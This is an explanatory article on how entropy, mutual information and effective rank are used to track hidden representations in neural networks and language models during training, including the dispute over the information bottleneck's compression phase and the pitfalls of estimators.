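# Information-theoretic measures of hidden representations during training: what they show and where they mislead

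## What is measured inside a network during training, and why

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones. The network computes intermediate vectors, called hidden representations, between its input and output. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have summarised these vectors with quantities from information theory, the mathematics of coding and communication. They compute entropy, mutual information or a related count of dimensions at many points during training, plot the values over time, and try to infer what the network is learning.

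The best-known early account, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), claimed that layers first gain information about the labels and then, for most of training, lose information about the input. Researchers have since applied the approach to large language models.

### Layers, tokens and checkpoints

Each layer of a network takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and computes another. The hidden representation of an input at a given layer is the vector that the layer produces for that input. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small networks, the hidden layers had 2 to 12 neurons, and a representation had one number for each neuron. In a large language model, a representation has thousands of numbers.

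A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token position, and each of its layers does two things: an operation called attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the term "residual stream" to this habit of adding where older designs replace. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the computation of that layer, then *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

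$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The vector after the last layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and every layer's contribution. The model turns this sum into a probability for each possible next token. Measuring "layer 12" of a transformer means measuring a running total that includes whatever layers 1 to 11 added. If an early layer adds a large value to the stream, that value stays there until a later layer cancels it, and it can affect the measurement at every layer in between.

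To measure a layer, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and stacks the resulting vectors into a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the length of each vector. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a table for every layer of a model. A row may stand for one token or for a whole text, so the table can be used to study how vectors vary across tokens or across texts.

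To follow training, the researcher needs checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive moments. Most of them come from two public families of language models, EleutherAI's Pythia and AI2's OLMo. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order, which makes measurements easier to compare across sizes. Ideally, the researcher runs the same reference inputs through every checkpoint, so that only the weights differ from one measurement to the next.

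### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average number of bits needed to identify its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four outcomes has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same.

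Suppose now that a second quantity $T$ is known, for example the representation of the input at some layer. The conditional entropy $H(X|T)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T).$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $T$ is the average number of bits that knowing $T$ gives about $X$. It is symmetric in $X$ and $T$, and it is zero if they are independent.

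If a second layer computes $T_2$ from the first layer's output $T_1$ alone, then $T_2$ cannot contain more information about the input $X$ than $T_1$ does. This is the data processing inequality, $I(X;T_2) \le I(X;T_1)$, and it also holds for information about the label $Y$. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby use it to order the layers of a network, since neither kind of information can rise from the first hidden layer to the last.

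This result orders the layers only within a single checkpoint. A layer's information can rise or fall during training, because new weights make the layer a new function of the input. In a transformer, the result also applies only to the vectors at all positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information about the text from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions.

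### Four inputs and two labels

In a simple example, there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D. A and B are labeled "cat", and C and D are labeled "dog". The input has 2 bits of entropy and the label has 1. The example layer has one neuron, so it represents each input as a single number.

| What the layer does | A (cat) | B (cat) | C (dog) | D (dog) | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
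|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Merges inputs with the same label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Merges inputs with different labels | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps all four apart, codes scrambled | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Merges inputs with the same label, codes scrambled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the code identifies the input with no uncertainty, so the layer has 2 − 0 = 2 bits about the input and the full 1 bit about the label. In the second row, a code of 1 leaves A and B equally likely. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the layer has 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the input, but it still has 1 bit about the label. This layer has lost a distinction that the task does not need, which is what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby meant when they called the later part of training compression. The third layer also has 1 bit about the input, but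 it has no information about the label.

The last two rows use the same codes as the first two but assign them to inputs differently, and neither number changes. Mutual information depends only on which inputs share a code, not on where the codes lie or which of them are neighbours, so $I(X;T)$ stays the same under any invertible recoding of $T$.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby regard this invariance as a strength. Two networks whose individual neurons respond to different features may carry the same information, and the measure then gives them the same value. But Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also write that the invariance has a "high cost", since mutual information alone does not distinguish a simple rule from one that is close to random. In the first row of the table, for example, a single cut between 2 and 3 separates cats from dogs, which a later neuron can do with one threshold. In the scrambled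 fourth row, the labels run cat, dog, cat, dog along the line, and separating them takes three cuts. If training turned the fourth row into the first, the next layer could separate the classes much more easily, but the mutual information would not change.

Mutual information can also be at its maximum before the network has learned anything. If a layer's random weights happen to send the four inputs to four different numbers, the layer already has 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label.

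Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby make distance count again by adding a little noise, so that the label becomes probabilistic and depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes. The result then also depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Other researchers use measures that depend on geometry from the start. The most common is effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of representations uses.

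### Why researchers track these quantities

The usual argument for measuring a network's internal representations is that the loss leaves too much out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo and Pythia models through training and found that the loss fell almost without interruption while effective rank fell, rose and fell again. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a curve of the same general shape for a related measure on Pythia-1.4B. The loss could miss such changes because it is an average over all tokens, so a skill that matters for few of them barely moves it, and because very different internal arrangements can produce equally good predictions. Internal measures also need careful interpretation, since an internal rearrangement may have no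 effect on what the model can do.

Effective rank is also easier to measure than benchmark performance because it needs only text, not questions with known answers. Li and colleagues report that it requires about 10,000 samples and that the amount of computation grows as the square of the vector length. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which compares models trained on formal derivations before language, tracks effective rank on 15,000 held-out texts. Measuring mutual information with a label does require labels, but a language model's text already contains them, because the desired output is the text that comes next.

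These measures also describe a whole layer or a whole model. Much interpretability research instead looks for circuits, small groups of components that together perform an identifiable function. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that large systems are hard to understand from their parts alone, and averages an entropy over all layers to describe an entire model with one number. A change in that number does not show which component caused it.

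Researchers outside this line of work also want descriptions above the level of single components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its long-standing focus on decomposing models completely. The team now puts more weight on near-term safety work, such as catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. These priorities are a reason to look inside models during training, but they are not evidence that entropies or ranks are the right measures to use.

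Researchers hope to use the curves to detect collapse, a state in which the representations are concentrated in a few directions. *NITP* (2026), which proposes an additional training objective for language models, measured the effective rank of the last layer at intervals during training. The effective rank dropped early and stayed low under ordinary next-token prediction, but remained substantially higher under the new objective. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's geometry could also help researchers choose which checkpoint, or saved copy, to train further for a particular task.

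Researchers also want to know when a structure forms or disappears. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) computed effective rank at every saved checkpoint while a language model learned to forecast time series, and interpreted a sharp fall in effective rank on text inputs as the model forgetting language.

Effective rank may be a limited guide to a model's performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last hidden representation into scores for the next token. A higher rank generally went with a lower loss, but some models with a high rank performed badly, chiefly those trained on few tokens in large batches. On unfamiliar kinds of text, performance followed the ordinary loss and had no consistent relation to the rank. This result concerns a matrix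 of weights, and hidden representations could behave differently. Still, anyone who proposes to pick checkpoints by effective rank should show that it works better than the loss, which every training run already records.

### From a model to a claim about it

"Model understanding" can mean what the model has learned, such as how to tell cats from dogs, or what researchers have learned about the model, such as that one of its layers no longer distinguishes A from B. Discussions of these curves easily confuse the two. Researchers can learn something about the model from a measurement without establishing anything about what the model has learned. In the table, for example, the layer with merged codes carries 1 bit about the label, but that doesn't show whether the network would label a fifth animal correctly.

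To make a claim about what a model has learned, a researcher has to choose a quantity to measure, an estimator for it, a set of inputs and a way to interpret the result.

A claim that entropy fell during training is incomplete unless it specifies which entropy was measured. Skean and colleagues use "prompt entropy" for the spread of the tokens within one text and "dataset entropy" for the spread of the averages of many texts. A layer that pulls the tokens of each text close together but keeps different texts far apart has low prompt entropy and high dataset entropy.

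An estimator is a procedure that turns a finite sample of representations into a number. The four-input example did not need one, because all the probabilities were known. Real representations are long lists of finely graded numbers, so 10,000 different texts will usually give 10,000 different vectors. If only identical vectors count as the same, each vector identifies its text, and the estimated mutual information with the input is log₂ 10,000, about 13.3 bits, whatever the network has learned. The researcher therefore has to decide when two vectors are close enough to count as the same, and that decision affects the result. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal intervals. Conklin and colleagues compare each vector with a set of random directions and assign it partly to each.

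The inputs can change the curve even when the model and the formula stay fixed. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, the effective rank of the same retrained language model fell moderately on time series and sharply on text. The choice of tokens may matter too. Li and colleagues used the last token of each text and found that effective rank recovered after an early fall, whereas *NITP* used all the tokens in a training batch and found that it fell and stayed low under the standard objective. The two studies also used different models, so the choice of tokens can't be assumed to explain the whole disagreement, but neither curve shows how effective rank behaves in general.

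A fall in effective rank on text means that the vectors for text vary along fewer directions than before. Concluding that the model is forgetting is an interpretation, because forgetting concerns what the model can still do with text. Testing its performance on text would show this more directly. Li and colleagues link changes in effective rank to changes in what the models can do, but they acknowledge that their findings are "primarily correlational".

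## Mutual information with inputs and labels

The 2017 claim about compression comes from a theory of what a good representation should keep. Researchers have argued ever since over whether real networks follow that theory, and much of the argument is about how to estimate mutual information.

### The information bottleneck

A classifier needs the part of its input that bears on the label and can do without the rest. In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek turned this idea into an optimisation problem, the information bottleneck. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe it as a search for the representation $T$ that has the least information about the input $X$ while keeping at least a chosen amount about the label $Y$. The usual form puts both requirements into one quantity to minimise:

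$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. For the four animals in the earlier table, a layer that keeps all four apart scores $2-\beta$, a layer that merges inputs with the same label scores $1-\beta$, and a layer that gives all four the same code scores 0. The lowest score is best. With $\beta = 2$ the scores are 0, −1 and 0, so the best layer merges by label. With $\beta = 0.5$ they are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the best layer discards all information about the input.

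The best representation may also assign inputs to codes at random, with probabilities that satisfy

$$p(t|x) \propto p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{KL}[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)\,]\big).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. An input is likely to get a code when the two predict nearly the same label distribution, even if the inputs that share the code look different.

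The information plane plots $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. Each layer is one point at each checkpoint, so it traces a path during training. A layer moves up as it gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input.

Ordinary training lowers the loss without reference to the bottleneck. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that networks still reach bottleneck solutions when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples.

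### The 2017 experiment

The task was synthetic. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary digits representing 12 points on a sphere, so there were 4,096 possible patterns. The label depended on a property that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Patterns that rotate into one another form 64 groups, so a layer needed at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the input's 12 bits to keep everything relevant to the label. After Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby added noise to the label, the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about it.

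The networks had up to seven hidden layers, of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The researchers measured each layer by recording which of 30 equal intervals, or bins, each neuron's output fell into for each of the 4,096 patterns. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights and training examples.

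In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the rest of the roughly 10,000 epochs, they lost information about the input, which is called compression. In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, information about the label mostly kept rising during compression. In networks trained on only 5%, compression removed information about the label too, which the paper compares to overfitting.

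Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to a change in the gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights. At first, the gradients were largely similar across batches. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were much larger than the average gradient, and the weights drifted almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift makes layers lose details of the input that are not needed to predict the labels, and that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit. They also compared the trained layers with the equation for optimal codes and found that five layers were very close to the theoretical limit.

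The paper's information-plane curves all come from small artificial problems. Its one result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, concerns only the gradients.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

These networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same hidden representation. For discrete values, $H(T|X) = 0$ and therefore $I(X;T) = H(T)$. Tanh never maps two different numbers to the same output, and with almost any weights, two patterns give different vectors even in a layer of two neurons. The 4,096 equally likely patterns therefore produce 4,096 equally likely vectors, and every layer has log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input and 0.99 bits about the label at every checkpoint.

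If the inputs are continuous, $I(X;T)$ is typically infinite. Suppose one neuron computes $T = \tanh(X)$ for a real number $X$. Each further decimal place of $T$ reveals more decimal places of $X$, without limit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem showing that $I(X;T)$ is also infinite for every layer of a deep network with tanh or similar activation functions, for almost all weights.

The 2017 curves could move only because of the bins. The bins divide the space of representations into cells, and two inputs collide if they land in the same cell. If cell $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $N$ inputs, the binned estimate is

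$$I(X;\mathrm{bin}(T)) = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c.$$

The last term is zero when every input has its own cell, and it grows as more inputs share cells. For 4,096 inputs, the estimate is 12 bits if no inputs share a cell, 11 bits if they share cells in pairs, and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two cells.

Bin width determines what counts as a collision. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recomputed the curves for the 2017 network with several bin widths and got very different shapes. With the narrowest bins, the curves were almost flat at the full 12 bits. But with 30 bins per neuron, a layer of two neurons has only 900 cells, so its estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits.

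Binned estimates of mutual information can also violate the data processing inequality, which the true values must obey. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used 30 bins on a ReLU network and found that the estimated information about the label increased between some layers.

### How one neuron can produce both phases

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the rise and fall to the shape of tanh. They used a single neuron that multiplies its input by a weight and applies an activation function. A version with four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, can be worked out by hand. For tanh, this version uses the same 30 bins as in 2017, each about 0.067 wide. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, it uses bins of the same width, starting at zero.

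| Weight | Outputs with tanh | Binned estimate | Outputs with ReLU | Binned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −0.995, 0.995, 1.000 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 bits |

When the weight is tiny, the tanh outputs lie close to zero and fill only two bins. A moderate weight spreads them over four. A large weight saturates the neuron, pushing the outputs close to −1 and 1, where they fill two bins again. The estimated mutual information rises and then falls, although the true value is 2 bits throughout, the neuron has learned nothing, and the example has no labels.

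ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep moving apart as the weight grows. Its true mutual information is always 1.5 bits, because the two negative inputs both become zero. With the continuous, bell-shaped input that Saxe and colleagues used, the estimate for tanh eventually falls to about 1 bit, while the estimate for ReLU keeps growing as the positive outputs spread over more bins.

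Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a real tanh network can follow the same course as the table.

### The dispute over compression

Saxe and colleagues then tested whole networks. They reproduced the 2017 curves with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range of activations reached in training into 100 bins. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with a kernel-based estimate instead of bins.

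They also found that compression and generalisation (good performance on inputs outside the training data) did not always occur together. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but overfitted. Two networks with purely linear layers did not compress, yet one generalised well and the other badly. They could calculate the information exactly for the linear networks after assuming a fixed amount of noise, so these two results do not depend on bins.

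Computing each weight change from the whole training set, instead of from random batches, tests whether compression depends on randomness. The tanh networks trained this way compressed just as they did with random batches. The change in the gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress, so it cannot be the cause of compression.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in an updated version of the paper, describe a further experiment that supports part of the original intuition. They used a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input did not fall. The network learned to ignore the noise, but it did so while it was fitting the labels, and the change was not visible in the total.

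According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Noshad and colleagues (2019) then applied a new estimator, EDGE, to the ReLU case and observed both phases.

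Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a weakness in the ReLU measurements, which used a single set of bins to cover the largest activation in any layer at any epoch. Because the largest activations of different layers and epochs can differ by a factor of 100, all of a layer's values might fall into the lowest bin at some epochs. They instead chose bin edges separately for each layer and epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct values. They also tried adding noise in proportion to a layer's largest activation.

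With these estimators, ReLU networks behaved differently depending on their starting weights. Some compressed first and fitted later, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over 50 starts, the curve was nearly flat. Networks with several other activation functions without an upper limit did compress on average, though tanh networks compressed most. Penalizing large weights made ReLU networks compress too. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer, but not in the hidden layers.

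These results show that the curve can fall without saturation. They do not show that the adaptive estimate is more accurate, because the true value is still constant or infinite. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten can change a fixed-bin estimate but not the adaptive one. Fixed bins measure how many representations lie within a set distance of each other, while adaptive bins measure something closer to how crowded the representations are relative to the layer's scale.

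### Noisy networks and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by making noise part of the network. Each hidden neuron adds a small random number to its output, so the same input gives a slightly different representation each time. $I(X;T)$ is then finite, and it changes with the weights. A little noise did not reduce accuracy. Networks trained on MNIST made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

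In such a network, mutual information measures roughly how many groups of inputs can be told apart despite the noise. One of the paper's examples is a tanh neuron with the inputs −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the neuron's output carries about 2 bits of information about the input. If training moves the three outputs of the first class so close together that the noise hides their differences, the output distinguishes only the two classes, which split the inputs three to one, and the information falls to about 0.81 bits.

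In the larger noisy networks, mutual information fell during training in some cases and not in others, but it always tracked how tightly the representations clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues found that ordinary deterministic networks also cluster inputs of the same class, and that the binned estimate measures this clustering. The 2017 curves therefore recorded a real change, in which representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together, but the layers had not lost information in the strict sense.

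The method is hard to scale because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. One set of curves in theory needed four billion samples to guarantee an error below a tenth of the plot's height, although four million were enough in practice.

The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) concludes that clustering, a geometric kind of compression, seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new inputs. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, adds that some very accurate networks are invertible by design, so their inputs can always be reconstructed exactly and their layers cannot lose any information about them.

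### Networks with an exact value

By 2021, six of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list had observed compression, six had not, and nine had mixed results. So that their own results would not depend on an estimator, they trained networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values. With 8 bits per neuron, the network rounds each activation to one of 256 levels before passing it to the next layer. The rounding resembles binning, but the network itself computes with the rounded values, so two inputs whose activations round to the same values are indistinguishable to later layers.

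They used the 2017 task and repeated each experiment 50 times. Because they ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, they could calculate the mutual information exactly.

| Part of the network | With tanh hidden layers | With ReLU hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layers | Nearly constant, close to the maximum | Fitting, little or no compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting, then a slight further rise |
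| Output layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting and compression |

Both sides were partly right. Compression can occur without measurement error, and Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original results were not artefacts of binning. But most hidden layers did not compress, and the ReLU result matched the findings of Saxe and colleagues.

The exact mutual information values also depend on the network's numerical precision. With 32 bits per neuron, the networks lost almost no information between layers. With 4 bits, the curves looked like the earlier binned ones, but the networks fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse bins ignore distinctions that a network needs for a good fit.

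On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Most of the wider networks reached close to or above 95%. The widest were among the most accurate, yet the exact mutual information in their hidden layers barely changed during training.

### When the sample is too small

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies networks at the lowest precision, where hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer of $D$ such neurons has $2^D$ possible states, so its entropy is at most $D$ bits and can be estimated without binning. The usual plug-in estimate puts the frequency of each state in a sample into the entropy formula.

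The researchers first tested this estimate on artificial data with known entropy. They drew 1,000 samples of $D$ independent random bits, whose true entropy is proportional to $D$. The estimate began to fall short at about $D = 8$ and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Twenty fair bits, for example, have about a million possible states, so nearly every sample is unique and the estimate is close to 10 bits, although the true entropy is 20. If training reduced a layer's entropy from 40 bits to 20, the estimate would hardly change.

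The 2017 experiment did not have this problem, because its 4,096 patterns were all the possible inputs. A sample of images or texts covers only a small part of what a network could receive. By the rule that Nothnagel and Geiger adopt, 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary neurons. A language model's hidden representation has thousands of numbers, so even if a researcher reduced each one to a single bit, the estimate would usually be close to the logarithm of the sample size.

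Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on four datasets and measured only layers small enough for the estimate to work. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum. In one MNIST network it ended slightly above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had mostly reduced its inputs to ten patterns, one for each digit.

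This is strong evidence that information about the input can fall, but weaker evidence for a separate late phase. In the plotted examples, this information was highest at the first epoch, and in the MNIST network the main fall happened within the first hundred of 3,000 epochs. The random starting weights already produced many different binary patterns, so there was no initial rise. In a tanh network, small starting weights put most outputs into a few bins, as in the first row of the one-neuron table, which may explain part of the early "fitting" rise. Lower information about the input did not consistently go with better generalisation; the relationship depended on the task, the architecture and the penalty on large weights.

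### Measuring recoverability instead

Another option is to ask how well a simple model can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image-recognition networks. They sampled small patches of each layer's input, trained a decoder to reconstruct them, and tested it on new patches. Their score is

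$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared reconstruction error}}{\text{variance of the input}}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing the average. Unlike mutual information, the score depends on how the layer arranges its codes. If the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, a linear decoder scores 1. If they receive the codes 1, 3, 2 and 4 instead, the layer still has 2 bits of information about the input, but the best linear decoder scores only 0.64.

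Spiridonov and colleagues also scored each layer with random weights in place of the trained ones. Comparing the two scores separates the effect of training from the effect of the layer's shape, and most of the information-plane studies lack this comparison. Among layers that read more than one position at a time, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the nine networks. The layer's shape accounted for much of this drop, and the effect of training differed between architectures.

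The paper states that recoverability is not Shannon information. Recoverability depends on the decoder and gives more weight to the directions in which the input varies most. The experiments measured how well each layer's own input could be recovered, rather than the network's input. They covered only fully trained networks, so they do not show how recoverability changes during training.

### Checking an estimator on known answers

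A researcher who still needs a value in bits can first try the estimator on data for which the answer is known. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, test estimators that train a neural network to tell matching pairs of samples from mismatched ones. For two bell-shaped variables with correlation $\rho$, the exact answer is

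$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share about 1.2 bits of mutual information, so ten independent pairs share about 12 bits. Estimates from InfoNCE, a popular method, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128. A curve that levels off at 7 bits may therefore have reached that limit.

An estimator that works on easy cases can fail on harder ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues cubed one of the variables, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged because cubing is reversible. An estimator based on linear correlations then failed, while the neural estimators still came close to the true value. When the researchers passed both variables through fixed random networks, every estimate was too low.

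A more realistic test uses pairs of noisy MNIST images that share only the digit they show. If the ten digits are equally common and legible despite the noise, the two images share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, however many pixels they have. Abdelaleem and colleagues report that their procedure succeeds on noisy MNIST, and that on artificial data with 500 dimensions it can work with as few as 256 samples. The procedure requires the two variables to be related through a small number of hidden factors. It also repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, because an estimate that changes with the number of samples suggests bias.

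Calibrating the estimator cannot make $I(X;T)$ informative in an ordinary deterministic network, because the true value there is either constant during training or infinite. Calibration is useful when the true value is finite and training can change it, as in a network with built-in noise.

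## Entropy and effective rank from eigenvalues

Most researchers who follow large language models through training measure how widely the hidden representations are spread in space and summarise the spread with an entropy, rather than estimating mutual information. The calculation needs neither bins nor added noise, and the result is always finite. However, this entropy is a different quantity from Shannon's, and researchers use the same names for several versions of it.

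### From a table of vectors to one number

The calculation starts from the table $Z$, which has one row for each of $N$ representations and $D$ columns.

1. Choose whether to centre the table, which means subtracting the average row from every row.
2. Form the Gram matrix $K = ZZ^\top$, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows, or the matrix $Z^\top Z$, which is $N$ times the covariance matrix if the table is centred. Both have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the smaller matrix will do.
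3. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each one is the sum of the squared lengths of the representations along one direction, and the directions are all perpendicular to one another.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, which gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one.
5. Compute the Rényi entropy of the shares, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

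6. For an effective rank, take the exponential of the entropy, $e^{S}$ with natural logarithms or $2^{S}$ with bits.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is Shannon's formula applied to shares of spread instead of probabilities. Most studies of language models use this case, also known as von Neumann entropy.

Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, introduced this matrix-based entropy to avoid estimating a probability distribution from a sample. They start with a matrix of similarities between every pair of data points, computed with a kernel. The dot product in step 2 is the linear kernel; Gaussian kernels are also common. The entropy is 0 if all the data lie along one direction and $\log n$ if $n$ directions have equal shares, in which case the effective rank is $n$. For values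 in between, Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

At most $\min(N, D)$ eigenvalues are non-zero, so the entropy cannot exceed $\log \min(N, D)$. For a text of 512 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit is 9 bits, or an effective rank of 512, whatever the model has learned. Centring lowers the limit to $\log\min(N-1, D)$.

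Centring can change the result much more than that. The four representations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all have the same large first coordinate. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 400, 2 and 2, and the effective rank is 1.06. Centring removes that shared coordinate, which leaves eigenvalues of 0, 2 and 2 and an effective rank of 2.

### Singular values or eigenvalues

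Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed effective rank for signal processing. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with any spread, however small. In one of their examples, four variables have a correlation of $\rho$ with their neighbours. The ordinary rank stays at 4 for any $\rho$ between −1 and 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 at $\rho = 0$ to about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$.

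Their formula differs from the steps above in one respect: it normalises the singular values of a matrix. The singular values of $Z$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$, and taking the square root makes the shares more equal. Suppose that the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1:

- Normalising the singular values gives shares of 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, and an effective rank of 2.21.
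- Normalising the eigenvalues, which are 100, 1, 1 and 1, gives shares of 100/103, 1/103, 1/103 and 1/103, and an effective rank of 1.18.
- Using order $\alpha = 2$ on the eigenvalues gives $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, or 1.06.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective rank for judging the quality of a neural network's representations without labelled data. Its measure uses singular values, as Roy and Vetterli's does, but adds a tiny constant to each value's share of the total for numerical stability. Later researchers have used the name RankMe for a different calculation.

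| Source | What the shares are computed from | Centring | What they report | Result for 10, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | Singular values of $Z$ | None in the formula | Effective rank, "RankMe" | 2.21 |
| Li and colleagues | Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | Assumed | Effective rank, also "RankMe" | 1.18 |
| Skean and colleagues | Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix | None in the formula | Entropy | 0.16 (natural logarithm), or 1.18 as an effective rank |

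The confusion is understandable because Roy and Vetterli's formula accepts any matrix, and the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. The formula gives 2.21 for $Z$ and 1.18 for the covariance matrix. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) call their entropy "equivalent" to RankMe, but the two differ in the normalisation and the final exponential.

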